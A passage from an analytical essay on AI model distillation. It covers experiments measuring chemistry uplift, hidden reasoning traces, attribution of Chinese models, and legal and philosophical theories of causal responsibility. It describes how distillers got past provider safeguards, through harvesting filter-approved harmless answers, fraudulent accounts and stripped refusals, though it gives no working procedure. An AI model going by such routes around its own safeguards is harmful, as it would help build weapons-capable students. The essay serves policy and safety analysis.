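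The student also needed answers on the right subject. Harmless answers from more distant sciences closed only about 7 to 17 percent of the gap, compared with 33.7 percent for those from the closest harmless subject. The distant answers had a similar length and format, so the student can't have improved just by copying Claude's style. More data also helped, but performance on some tasks levelled off after 500 examples, while on others it kept rising up to 10,000. The distiller chooses the subject and the amount of data, and so contributes more than the labour of running the training program.

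### What the provider's safeguards changed

A provider can refuse to supply harmful training data. To estimate how much this helps, Kaunismaa and colleagues trained Llama separately on harmful and harmless answers from the same Claude model. The harmful answers closed 50.9 percent of the gap and the harmless ones 33.7 percent, so limiting the distiller to harmless answers reduced the gain by about a third. A closed model's refusals therefore have a real benefit even when distillation is possible. But harmless answers from a newer model, Claude 4 Opus, closed 71.1 percent of the gap, so the improvement in the teacher more than offset that benefit.

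The researchers also tried a demonstration system with strong filters, which had withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it. It refused 99.92 percent of their original harmless questions. They then collected its answers to other harmless questions that the filters allowed. A student trained on those answers closed 49.0 percent of the gap, compared with 47.2 percent for a student of an unfiltered Claude.

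These results don't show that the filters made the student better. The two students learned from different questions, and changing the harmless dataset can easily move the result by a few points. Two such sets from Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 38.8 and 33.7 percent. The filters appear to have stopped the researchers' first approach almost completely and done little against their second. They also blocked basic chemistry questions, and any stricter version would inconvenience honest customers even more.

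### Why the percentages are not shares of responsibility

PGR gives the student's position between two scores. Here it is 38.8 percent, and the remaining 61.2 percent is skill that the student failed to acquire. The formula therefore doesn't support treating 38.8 percent as the teacher's share of the danger and 61.2 percent as the base's.

The gain depended on both models. Further training of Llama achieved little without Claude's text. That text came to roughly 9.7 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), far too little to train a useful language model without Llama or some other base. The previous section described the same interaction for harm instead of skill, and the experiment gives no reason to divide the gain between the two models one way rather than another.

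Kaunismaa and several of his colleagues come from other organisations, but part of the team worked at Anthropic, which has a stake in the results. The findings are unflattering to Anthropic because they show that its safeguards failed to prevent the transfer. The tests have more serious limits. They covered only eight tasks, the models produced only written answers, and newer models have replaced all the base and teacher models. A stronger modern base might gain less because it already knows the chemistry, or more because it learns better.

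The average over eight tasks may also overstate the practical help, because gains were generally smallest on tasks about synthesis. Someone trying to make a weapon has to complete every necessary step, so good advice on purification is of limited use to a person who cannot make the substance.

### Visible answers and hidden reasoning

Chemistry and cybersecurity are areas of concern. In cybersecurity, the question has been how much a distiller gains from the teacher's hidden reasoning, beyond what it gains from the output any customer can see.

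In November 2026 OpenAI described an internal study of this. Every training run started from the same pretrained student. One version learned from what users normally see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's interactions with software tools. The other had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The training material came from coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

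After the first round of training, the student with the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests than the student that had seen only summaries. OKDIARIO reports that after further training, the student with the traces led only when it could use the largest amount of computing power tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies the further training as reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and learns from rewards for success. The article reports that the advantage persisted at higher levels of computing power but omits the reversal at lower ones.

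OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. That inference is reasonable for attackers with a lot of computing power, who may be the most worrying ones, but weaker for everyone else. A serious distiller is likely to continue with reinforcement learning, after which the hidden reasoning traces gave no consistent advantage. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep its models' reasoning hidden, so independent replication would be valuable.

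The study's baseline limits what it can show about how much the teacher and the base model each contributed. OpenAI compared a student trained on exact traces with one trained on visible outputs, which isolates what the exact traces add but doesn't show how much either gained over the untrained student. Both press accounts give only the direction of the results, without scores, so the size of the effect can't be compared with the chemistry percentages.

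A provider that hides its model's reasoning still gives customers the answers, summaries and tool use they pay for, and a distiller can train on those too. Kaunismaa's chemistry experiment worked with ordinary written answers. Hiding the reasoning may reduce the provider's contribution, but it doesn't close the route that experiment used.

### How far anyone can attribute real models

The researchers in both experiments chose the student model and its training data. Outsiders trying to measure how much distillation helped a commercial Chinese model can do neither. According to CNAS, they would need a comparison in which the developer's model is trained twice under otherwise identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Analysts lack the developer's baseline model, its proprietary training data and the distilled data, which is scattered across several American companies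 that host models. CNAS adds that such training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the research group Epoch AI projects they will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

The comparison could cost less if the distilled data entered only at a late stage, because a laboratory could then train two versions from one pretrained model, as OpenAI did in its study. But CNAS explains that distillers can also use a teacher model to write or clean data for pretraining, the early phase in which a model learns general patterns from large amounts of text, and to grade attempts during reinforcement learning. A comparison that varied only the final fine-tuning data would miss those contributions. The laboratory that did the distilling knows at which stages it used the teacher and could make the comparison, but it has little reason to publish the result.

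Attribution is easiest for outsiders in third-party retraining, where several organisations share the causation, because the base model is public. If the student is public too, anyone can test both models and measure the improvement, although separating the teacher's effect from the effect of training in general still requires a control like the textbook comparison. When a laboratory distils into its own base model and publishes the result, outsiders usually see only the finished student. If the student is private, they may see nothing.

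Without the right comparison, people have counted what distillers took. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. CNAS cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that these came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens in supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) for its R1 model, and CNAS says that even a third of Lambert's total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". That is somewhat overstated, since an equal split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times the R1 figure.

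Even this large volume is a poor measure of danger. The chemistry dataset from Claude was less than one fifteen-thousandth the size of Lambert's lower estimate, yet it closed more than a third of the gap. A large collection of ordinary coding answers might add less to the risk of chemical weapons than a small one on a relevant subject. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student model's ability depends not only on the number of outputs but also on other factors, including the computing power available for training.

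Epoch AI has tested publicly available distilled models, which is a more direct approach. CNAS reports that these limited measurements found a meaningful improvement on specific benchmarks, or standard tests. This supports the general claim that distillation works outside a safety laboratory. However, the measurements give no figure for any of the disputed Chinese models, and a model can improve on a benchmark without gaining a dangerous skill.

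CNAS also infers a benefit from the companies' behaviour. Skilled, fiercely competitive companies would be unlikely to invest so much in collecting outputs if they gained nothing. This is persuasive evidence of some benefit, but the benefit might only be saved money or time, and a company could have reached the same ability later without distilling. Having a dangerous model a year earlier still adds to marginal risk, but CNAS's inference doesn't show whether distillation let a company build such a model sooner or made possible one that would otherwise never exist.

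Test results have the same weakness. In June 2026 CNAS observed that Chinese models were closer to American ones on science and software benchmarks than on tests of abstract reasoning. Distillation could explain this, since technical skills may be easier to extract, but developers may also have chosen to spend scarce resources on skills customers will pay for. CNAS says the two explanations cannot be distinguished without the missing inputs. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford likewise treats the attacks as a serious problem but says it is unclear how much capability they transferred.

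Documents from China show more clearly that distillation is practiced there than what effect it has. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other records. They show Chinese researchers using American models to answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems, and companies building software to automate the process. According to the report, distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller system but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. This is consistent with the chemistry result, where the benefit shrank as the training subject became less related to the test tasks.

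The dispute over Kimi K3 shows that there can be strong evidence that a developer accessed a closed model but only weak evidence that its own model learned from it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic alleges Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period, and recovered Claude's full reasoning from saved data. OpenAI separately described a July campaign of 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users, centered on people associated with Moonshot. If the allegations are right, people at Moonshot were trying to collect valuable training material, but the allegations don't establish how much of it went into K3.

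The campaign targeting OpenAI's models is a particularly poor explanation for K3 because most of its requests probably came too late to help build the model, although they could have served a successor. Their volume peaked on July 24 and 25, and Moonshot was already denying that month that K3 came from distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models, according to Tom's Hardware.

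Showing that K3 writes or reasons like an American model would not settle the question either, because developers often learn from one another's models. On Interconnects, Lambert says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and that the Olmo models he worked on learned from a mixture of open and closed ones. A model could therefore resemble Claude because its developer trained it on Claude's outputs, on the outputs of another model that had learned from Claude, or on material similar to what Claude learned from. Resemblance may justify an investigation, but it cannot show how much Anthropic's API added to K3's abilities, let alone to any danger K3 poses.

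### What the results put in the risk table

These results give the four worlds in the risk table very uneven support.

| World | What researchers have measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model | Nothing directly | What misusers achieve with textbooks, search engines and their own skill |
| Open weights only | The base's written answers before training, and after training without a stronger teacher | What misusers achieve with those answers |
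| API only | Claude's written answers with its safeguards bypassed | How often misusers get past the safeguards, and what they then achieve |
| Both | The student's written answers after distillation | What misusers achieve with the student |

The textbook experiment belongs in the second row, not the first, because it tested a Llama model that had trained on textbooks. Finding out what happens without either model would require testing people. The API figure is better understood as an upper limit. Claude with its safeguards bypassed outscored the student it taught in the main experiment, so distillation matters most when misusers can't easily bypass the safeguards.

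Nothing in the table measures real-world harm. Expected harm depends on how many people try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage success would do, and the chemistry scores relate only to the second. Even then, the relationship between scores and the chance of success may be far from proportional. For example, if a weapon requires six independent steps and better instructions raise the chance of completing each from 50 to 70 percent, the chance of completing all six rises more than sevenfold, from 1.6 to 11.8 percent. But if the instructions still contain a fatal error in one step, the chance stays at zero however much the other five improve.

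A student model that closes 40 percent of a gap in written skill could therefore raise harm by much more than 40 percent, or not at all. Outsiders can test the finished K3 but can't compare it with a version that never learned from Claude, so they can't estimate even how much distillation affected its written skill.

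## Causing, enabling and being able to prevent

Even if we could measure exactly what each model added to a student's skill, we would still not know who should answer for the harm. The legal scholar Tony Honoré explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. An employer may have to pay for harm an employee caused, and someone who possesses a firearm unlawfully commits an offence even if nobody gets hurt. But a person who causes an injury may owe nothing if they acted lawfully and carefully.

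People who say a company should answer for a dangerous student model may mean that the company helped to cause the harm, that it gave a wrongdoer the means, or that it could have stopped the harm more easily than anyone else. Each claim needs different evidence, and a different party may be responsible under each.

### When removing one party would change nothing

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If there is only one open base model and one closed API, all three parties are but-for causes, because the dangerous student model needs the weights, the teacher's answers and the distiller's training run. Last-in marginal risk is a quantitative version of this test, and both fail when a substitute exists.

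Honoré gives the example of two hunters who independently shoot a third person at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Each hunter can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, so under the but-for test neither caused the death, a conclusion almost nobody accepts. The four companies that could each report a marginal risk of zero were making the same argument as the hunters.

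Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, distinguish duplicative causation from preemption. In duplicative causation, for example, two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone, so both are causes. In preemption, one fire burns the house down before the other arrives, so only the first is a cause. The but-for test can't tell these cases apart, because it counts neither fire as a cause in either case.

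Most substitution between open models is preemption: one model is used, and another could have taken its place. Suppose a distiller could use either of two equally good base models, A and B, and trains A. Marginal risk and Shapley shares are the same for both, but only A was a cause of what happened, because B was never used. An example of duplication would be a distiller training one student on answers from two teachers when either set would have been enough.

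H. L. A. Hart and Honoré, drawing on John Stuart Mill, proposed a better test, which Richard Wright later named NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. For one of the hunters, the set includes his shot and a person standing in its path, but not the other hunter's shot. Those conditions were enough to kill the person, but would not have been without his shot, so his shot was a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other hunter.

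In the distillation example, the set contains A's weights, the teacher's answers, the training run and someone who uses the student to do harm. Without A's weights, the rest is not enough to produce the harm. The developer of A may reply that B could have taken A's place, but a set containing B's weights would also need a training run on B, which nobody carried out.

Some lawyers have tried to save the but-for test by describing the harm in more detail. If the harm is "death by two bullets", each bullet becomes necessary. Wright and Puppe object that this is circular, and that with enough detail it could make the victim's hat a cause of death. Likewise, defining the harm as "an attack that used a student of Llama" makes Llama necessary by definition.

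NESS has problems too. Honoré reports the objection that it depends on reliable generalisations about which conditions are enough for which results, and that these hardly exist for disease or human decisions. Nobody can list conditions that guarantee a misuser will succeed with a student model. Experiments could show at most that training on the teacher's answers raised the chance of success. The philosopher of law Michael Moore, who wrote the later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, says that some courts in effect accept a raised chance when proof is hard to get. They consider whether the harm would have been as likely without the defendant's act. This test suits distillation better, but a court would still need an estimate of the chance without the teacher, and researchers have not produced one.

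Any test of this kind also counts too many things as causes. Moore points out that the but-for test makes Henry VIII's obesity a cause of the Spanish Armada's defeat. The company that supplied electricity for the distiller's computers would count as a cause too. Courts exclude some causes partly by asking whether the wrongful aspect of what someone did caused the harm. In one of Moore's examples, a tree falls on a speeding train. The train would have avoided the tree by going slower, but also by going even faster, so exceeding the speed limit arguably did not cause the accident.

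Either company can help cause harm without its carelessness being a cause. Suppose a base developer skipped its safety tests, but the model would have passed them because no strong teacher existed yet. The release was a cause of the later harm, but skipping the tests was not. Similarly, a provider's answers can be a cause even though its poor identity checks were not, if the distiller could have collected the same harmless chemistry answers through one honest, paid account.

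### Many small contributions

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) considers cases in which people act together and are tempted to count only a share of the result. In one, a hundred people will die unless four rescuers join a mission, and only four are available. One of them could instead save fifty other people alone. If the four divide the credit equally, each saves twenty-five lives by staying, so leaving looks better. But if that rescuer leaves, fifty people are saved and a hundred die. Parfit concludes that each of the four saves all hundred, with the help of the others. He does not think it is a problem that the four totals add up to four hundred.

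The same reasoning applies to harm. In the table of four worlds, the API's Shapley share was 5, but withdrawing it would have prevented 9. If withdrawal cost 7, a provider that looked only at its share would keep the service running, allowing 9 units of harm to avoid a cost of 7. Shares may be useful for dividing a bill afterwards, but they are a bad guide to what a company should do.

Parfit also discusses a case like that of the two hunters. Neither shot made a difference, but he thinks it absurd to conclude that neither shooter acts wrongly. He argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. To avoid including everybody, he limits the set to the acts of the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. That group includes the two shooters but not the dancer Fred Astaire, even though the victim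 would also have lived if all three had acted differently.

This explains how a base developer with a perfect substitute could still act wrongly: it and its rival together made the distillation possible. But counting only the smallest group that could have prevented the harm creates a problem. With two bases and two APIs, preventing the distillation would require both base developers or both providers to hold back. The distiller could prevent it alone, and the misuser could prevent the attack alone. Each is a group of one, so a strict reading excludes all four companies, just as it excludes Fred Astaire in Parfit's example. Parfit admits that his rule needs a further claim when there is no single smallest group, as when five people stand on a platform that needs only four. Distillation looks like another such case. If the rule cleared everyone except the person at the end of the chain, there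 would be no point in discussing what anyone else owes.

In Parfit's best-known case, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that raises every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, and together they cause agony. Parfit argues that each acts wrongly if he knows how the machines work and believes that enough others will press their buttons. Shrader-Frechette (1987), with the accidents at Chernobyl and Bhopal in mind, agrees that people should not ignore effects too small to notice but calls Parfit's three main arguments "highly questionable". Her dispute with him is about harms too small to feel. Victims of a chemical attack would feel the harm, and only the separate contributions to it are small, so the torturers' knowledge is the more useful part of the example.

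A closed model's answers resemble the button presses. One answer about purifying a harmless substance adds almost nothing to a student model, but a large collection can add a lot. A provider that believes it is answering an isolated question does nothing wrong. Its position changes once it knows that the question is one of thousands whose answers someone is collecting for training.

Parfit argues that an engineer must not ignore a one-in-a-million daily chance that a reactor part will fail catastrophically, because there are many parts, many reactors and many days. Likewise, a base developer can't dismiss the risk from its weights just because any one download is very unlikely to lead to an attack. It has to multiply that chance by the number of downloads and by the size of the harm.

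### When someone else chooses to do the harm

A distiller who deliberately builds a weapons assistant makes a free choice after the two companies have acted. Courts often treat such a choice as breaking the causal chain between the earlier parties' actions and the harm.

Honoré illustrates the idea with someone who wrongfully blocks a footpath, forcing a walker to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker falls in, the person who blocked the path is responsible. If a passer-by throws the walker in, most people would blame the passer-by, even though the blocked path made this more likely too. Honoré defends the limit by arguing that without it, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctors who made it possible.

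According to Moore, a later actor breaks the causal chain only if they are a responsible agent who acts voluntarily, without coercion and for reasons the earlier party did not supply. They must also be seriously culpable, usually by intending the harm and sometimes by being reckless, but negligence is not enough.

The rule has an odd consequence for distillation. It shields the base developer and the provider if the distiller intends an attack, but leaves both exposed if the distiller was only trying to build a chemistry tutor and negligently causes an accident. The two companies may have behaved identically in both cases, so the rule is a poor guide to how careful they were.

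Moore explains that some courts look at whether the earlier party could have foreseen the later person's act. If so, the link between the earlier party and the harm can be restored. A related approach limits responsibility to the kind of harm that made the conduct careless. Dropping a can of nitroglycerin is careless because it may explode, so if the can instead cuts someone's toe and the person bleeds to death, the death falls outside that risk.

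If an act is careless because someone might deliberately exploit it, that exploitation is part of the risk. A caretaker who leaves a chemical store unlocked can't argue that a thief broke the causal chain, because the lock is there to keep thieves out. Closed providers likewise train their models to refuse harmful requests and run filters to prevent deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies could hardly claim afterwards that such misuse was unforeseeable. It is harder to say when they should have foreseen that another model could become dangerous by learning from harmless answers, but they have had clear warning since Kaunismaa and colleagues published their results in 2026.

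The purpose of a rule also limits which harms someone is responsible for when they break it. Honoré gives the example of a rule that factories must fence their machines. If its purpose is to keep workers' bodies away from moving parts, a worker made ill by the noise of an unfenced machine can't rely on it, even if a fence would have muffled the sound. A provider's ban on using its outputs to build competing models mainly protects its business. A distiller who breaks that ban wrongs the provider, but the breach is a poor basis for holding the distiller responsible for a chemical attack. Breaking a rule against collecting answers to build a model that helps with weapons would be a better basis, because that rule is meant to prevent such attacks.

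### Fraud, and what each company could have known

Defrauding the provider moves somewhat more of the responsibility to the distiller. Honoré notes that people naturally say a deceiver caused the deceived person's actions, but don't always say so of someone who merely gave advice or an opportunity. A distiller who opens accounts under false names has in this sense caused the provider to hand over its answers. But the false names made no difference if the provider would have sold the same answers to anyone with a credit card. The fraud also doesn't reduce the base developer's responsibility, because nobody has to deceive the developer to download weights it has published.

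A provider's responsibility depends heavily on what it knows. Suppose two providers give identical answers, which are used to train identical student models. At the first, a distiller spreads its questions over thousands of accounts opened with forged identity papers. The papers pass every reasonable check, and no account sends enough questions to attract attention. At the second, a single customer sends a hundred thousand chemistry questions in the same format. An employee reports that the customer is obviously building a training set, but a manager keeps serving the customer for the revenue.

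Both providers caused the harm under the NESS test, but only the second behaved badly. Courts punish a failure to intervene less readily than an action, but the second provider can't claim that it merely failed to intervene, because it kept selling the answers. The distiller's intention to do harm is also a weak excuse for this provider, which had been told that someone was harvesting its outputs and chose not to find out why. Most real providers probably fall between these two, with some warning signs and many innocent customers who look similar.

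Suppose two base developers publish identical weights. The first publishes when no closed model is much better at chemistry and nobody has shown that an open model can pick up such skill from a closed model's harmless answers. The second publishes after the chemistry experiment, when a stronger closed model is already on sale. Again, both developers make the same causal contribution, but only the second could have foreseen this use of its model.

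A developer today usually can't tell which teacher model will make its open model dangerous, but it has good reason to expect that one will. Bengio and colleagues write that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, so a developer should expect others to improve the model it publishes. Honoré notes a long dispute over whether someone must be able to foresee the specific harm to be responsible for it, or only its type. Some theorists hold that if the type was foreseeable, a careless person bears the risk that the harm will be much greater than expected. On their view, a developer that carelessly ignored the risk of retraining could not defend itself by saying that the teacher turned out to be unusually good.

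According to Moore, the law of injuries holds someone who negligently injures a person with an abnormally thin skull liable for the full injury, but a freakishly large natural event that comes later can relieve the defendant of liability. A teacher model already on sale when the developer releases its open model resembles the thin skull, because it is an existing condition. A teacher model that appears a year later is a new event, but it is hardly freakish, so it probably wouldn't relieve the developer in the same way.

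People have to judge a base developer by what it could have known when it published its model. The provider makes a new decision each time it renews an account or answers another batch of questions, so it can be at fault in June for selling a customer the same service it sold blamelessly in January.

The distiller has the weakest excuse, since it chose the teacher model, the questions and the base model, and can test the student. A distiller that strips out refusals and trains for hazardous chemistry can't plead ignorance of the danger, but one that builds and publishes a spreadsheet assistant, then later learns that a stranger has used it in a crime, has a much better case that the stranger broke the chain of causation.

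### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Blame is about past conduct, while a regulator choosing precautions cares about reducing future harm. The party best able to reduce it may have done nothing wrong.

The economist Ronald Coase made the classic version of this argument in 1960. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machines disturbed a doctor who had built a consulting room next door. Coase argued that the problem was reciprocal, although people would ordinarily say that the confectioner harmed the doctor. Protecting the doctor would harm the confectioner, and there would have been no conflict if the doctor had built the room elsewhere. In Moore's summary, if the parties can bargain cheaply, they will reach an efficient arrangement wherever the law puts liability. If bargaining is expensive, liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. Guido Calabresi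 developed this idea of the least-cost avoider in his work on accident law.

Distillation is reciprocal in the same way, because the weights and the API's answers make each other dangerous. But the confectioner and the doctor each stood to lose something and could negotiate, whereas an attack would harm members of the public, who have no practical way to bargain with either company.

Suppose, as before, that expected harm is 12 when both models are available. The base developer could take a precaution that costs 4, such as removing hazardous science from its training data. Checking accounts and watching for harvesting would cost the provider 2. These figures are invented, and the costs include any loss to honest users.

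| Precaution | Cost | Harm that remains | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Release side only | 4 | 5 | 12 − 5 − 4 = 3 |
| API side only | 2 | 4 | 12 − 4 − 2 = 6 |
| Both | 6 | 3 | 12 − 3 − 6 = 3 |

The API-side measure alone is best, although taking both would leave the least harm, because adding the release-side measure would prevent only 1 more unit of harm at a cost of 4. A regulator that starts with the release-side measure can miss this. Adding the API-side measure would then prevent 2 more units at a cost of 2, which only breaks even. The regulator might therefore stop at a net gain of 3 without noticing that replacing the release-side measure with the API-side one would double that gain.

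The example also shows what Coase meant about bargaining. If the base developer must pay for all the harm, doing nothing would cost it 12, and taking its own precaution would cost it 9 in total. It would do better to pay the provider anything between 2 and 5 to guard the API, and then pay for the remaining harm of 4. If the provider were liable instead, it would take the same precaution at its own expense. The parties choose the same measure under either rule, and only who pays changes. In practice, a base developer can't easily make such a deal with every provider whose model might become a teacher, so the choice of rule matters.

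If a second API serves distillers equally well and has no guard, distillers can move to it, and the first provider's measure cuts harm only to 10. That measure then prevents 2 units of harm at a cost of 2, for a net gain of 0. If the release-side measure still cuts harm to 5, its net gain is still 3, and it becomes the better choice. Adding the first provider's measure to it would not help. Even if the two together still cut harm to 3, their net gain would also be 3, and with an unguarded API available it would probably be lower.

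Getting both providers to act would be better, if someone can do it. Two API-side measures cost 4 and bring harm back down to 4, for a net gain of 4, but neither provider achieves anything by acting alone. Parfit discusses cases where each person does the best thing given what the other does, yet both end up with a worse result than they could have had. He argues that people in this position ought to ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and to persuade the others if they can. So the release-side measure is best only if the second provider can be neither persuaded nor legally compelled to act. A second unguarded base model would likewise weaken the release-side measure, and many capable base models are already public.

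With a single API, the provider remains the cheaper avoider as long as its measure reduces harm to below 7. The chemistry experiment gives reason to doubt that filters alone would reduce it that far, but the experiment did not test account checks or monitoring.

The release-side figure is just as uncertain. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open models without a supervised alternative pushes users towards informal channels and foreign providers, where oversight is weaker. If that is right, withholding a model could leave much more than 5 units of harm. Gomes also matches threats to possible remedies, which for distillation include watermarks, registries that record where models come from, and liability for infringing intellectual property. A watermark can help to trace a student after the event, and an intellectual property claim would compensate the provider,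 but neither compensates the victims of an attack. Gomes lists civil and criminal liability for foreseeable harm under a separate threat, large-scale misuse, but a dangerous student can involve both threats.

The distiller would often be the cheapest avoider, since it could decide not to train the student. Regulators should not count the lost profits of a planned attack as a cost. But a criminal group or a foreign laboratory may ignore any penalty, so regulators turn to the companies they can reach. They also need to judge the base developer's costs as they stand before it publishes the model. Otherwise a developer could escape a duty by publishing first and making the duty impossible to perform.

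Steven Shavell and other economists have studied accidents in which both sides can take care, such as collisions between drivers and cyclists. If drivers must pay for every collision, cyclists who expect full compensation have less financial reason to be careful. If drivers pay only when they are negligent, they will take the required care to avoid liability, and cyclists, who bear the remaining losses, have a reason to be careful too. In the table's example, a negligence rule that required only the API-side measure would lead the provider to spend 2 rather than risk paying for a much larger harm. The victims would bear the remaining 4 units. Unlike cyclists, they can do almost nothing to protect themselves, so even a rule that produces the best precautions may leave them with losses they could not have avoided.

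### Blame, compensation and prevention

Who answers for the risk therefore depends on whether the aim is to blame someone, compensate victims or prevent the next attack. Suppose a distiller uses forged papers to pass a provider's reasonable checks, trains an open model on the closed model's answers, and uses the result in an attack. Suppose also that the open model was published before anyone could have expected such a teacher. The distiller deserves the blame. Neither company did anything wrong, although the open model's weights and the closed model's answers were both causes of the attack.

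The distiller also owes compensation but is unlikely to pay it. Moore notes that when several wrongdoers cause one injury, courts commonly hold each liable for all of it, so victims can recover from whichever has money. That doesn't help when the only wrongdoer is a bankrupt criminal. But as Honoré's example of employers shows, lawmakers can make someone bear a risk without fault, so they could require AI companies to carry insurance or pay into a fund. The case for that would rest on who profits from the models and who can best spread the losses, and it would not imply that either company had behaved badly.

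The provider is better placed to prevent further cases because it can tighten its checks right away, while the base developer can no longer recall its weights. A regulator could reasonably order tighter checks even though the fraud was not the provider's fault. If the provider ignored the order and another distiller succeeded in the same way, the provider would deserve some of the blame as well.

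## What the open-weight developer should answer for

A base developer can't recall its weights, so it has to do almost everything it can about later distillation before it publishes. The argument for making the developer answer for that distillation has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.
2. The developer cannot see how other people train the model afterwards.
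3. It can foresee that some of them will train it on the outputs of stronger models.
4. Only the developer decides whether and when to publish the weights.
5. Therefore, before publishing, the developer should count what the model can become as well as what it already is.

Answering for the risk here means investigating it and taking precautions. It doesn't commit the developer to paying for every attack someone later carries out with a student of its model.

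### Objections to the premises

A developer can't undo an open-weight release the way it can undo an update to a closed model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model that August. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no reliable way to stop them from using or sharing their copies.

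A developer can't reverse a mistaken release, though some things limit the damage. Hosting sites can take the model down, and old weights can matter less over time because distillers will usually prefer a newer base when one is available. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced groups. But they also note that a single skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users, who then only have to run it.

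The developer can still trace some uses of its model after release. It can hide a watermark in the weights, scan hosting sites for altered copies, and use statistical methods to infer which base a model descends from. These methods need a student model that someone has published or that investigators have obtained, so they can't detect one that a criminal group keeps private. It is still fair to make developers answer for training they can't observe, because they chose a form of release that gives up monitoring rather than losing sight of their models by accident.

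A developer may foresee that people will retrain its model without foreseeing how capable they will make it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that developers should test a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the weights, including fine-tuning. A developer can run those tests with the teacher models it has now, but not with one that another company will launch next year. This is the most serious difficulty for the whole argument.

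The developer controls the release of its weights, but the closed provider decides when to launch the teacher. The fourth premise is true of the weights but doesn't cover the API, so it supports a duty for the developer without excusing the provider.

A developer might accept all four premises and still fairly object that the conclusion is one-sided. Later training also lets people adapt a model to neglected languages, run it on medical records that can't leave a hospital, or turn it into a tool for defending computer networks. If the developer has to count the harms that later training makes possible, it should count these benefits too, and a release can be justified even though some people will misuse the model. But the developer can't judge whether the benefits are worth the risk if it has measured only the risk of the unmodified model.

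### An assessment with no natural end

A developer that accepts this duty may never finish carrying it out. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that distillation produced larger gains when the teacher was more capable, so each new closed model can increase what every open model already released could be trained to do. If the developer had to account for every teacher that will ever exist, it could probably never release a capable model.

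Part of the answer is to measure marginal risk, because a stronger teacher also improves the bases that are already public. Suppose that on a 100-point test of hazardous skill, the best existing public base would score 50 after distillation from today's best teacher and 70 after distillation from next year's. A new base would score 55 and 78. The new base's score rises by 23 points, but its lead over the existing base, which represents its marginal risk, rises only from 5 to 8. As teachers improve, the marginal risk of a release can therefore grow more slowly than the hazardous skill it can reach.

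These figures are invented, and a new base model that learns unusually well could pull much further ahead. Small leads can also add up to a large total, as with the compounding releases described earlier. The developer therefore needs a limit on the total (here 78) as well as on the lead (here 8).

It also needs a date at which to stop looking ahead. Let $\mathcal{T}_h$ be the set of teachers that exist on release day or that the developer can reasonably expect within $h$ months, and let $C(B, T)$ be the hazardous capability of the best student that a capable distiller could make from base $B$ and teacher $T$. The developer then estimates

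$$C_h(B) = \max_{T \in \mathcal{T}_h} C(B, T),$$

which is the most dangerous student that someone could make from its base with any of those teachers. Setting $h$ to 0 gives the release-day test, and leaving it unlimited gives a test that hardly any capable model could pass. The one-year baseline suggested earlier corresponds to $h = 12$. There is nothing special about twelve months, but the period is long enough to include stronger teachers and short enough for forecasters to have some evidence.

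Nobody can collect answers from a model that doesn't exist yet, but the developer could train its base model on the outputs of several successive teachers, measure how quickly the students improve, and extend the trend. It could also train on the most hazardous material available today as a substitute for a better teacher. This may be too mild a test, because in the chemistry experiment, harmless answers from a later Claude model improved Llama more than harmful answers from an earlier one.

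A fixed horizon, such as 12 months, leaves out teachers that arrive soon after it ends, though a teacher released in month thirteen is as useful to a distiller as one released in month eleven. It also gives the developer a reason to forecast too little progress. An outside body could make the forecasts instead, and the developer could publish estimates for 6, 12 and 24 months to show how quickly the capability its model could reach through distillation is expected to grow. If a model looks safe at 12 months but clearly dangerous at 24, the developer should hesitate to release it, because the weights will still be in circulation.

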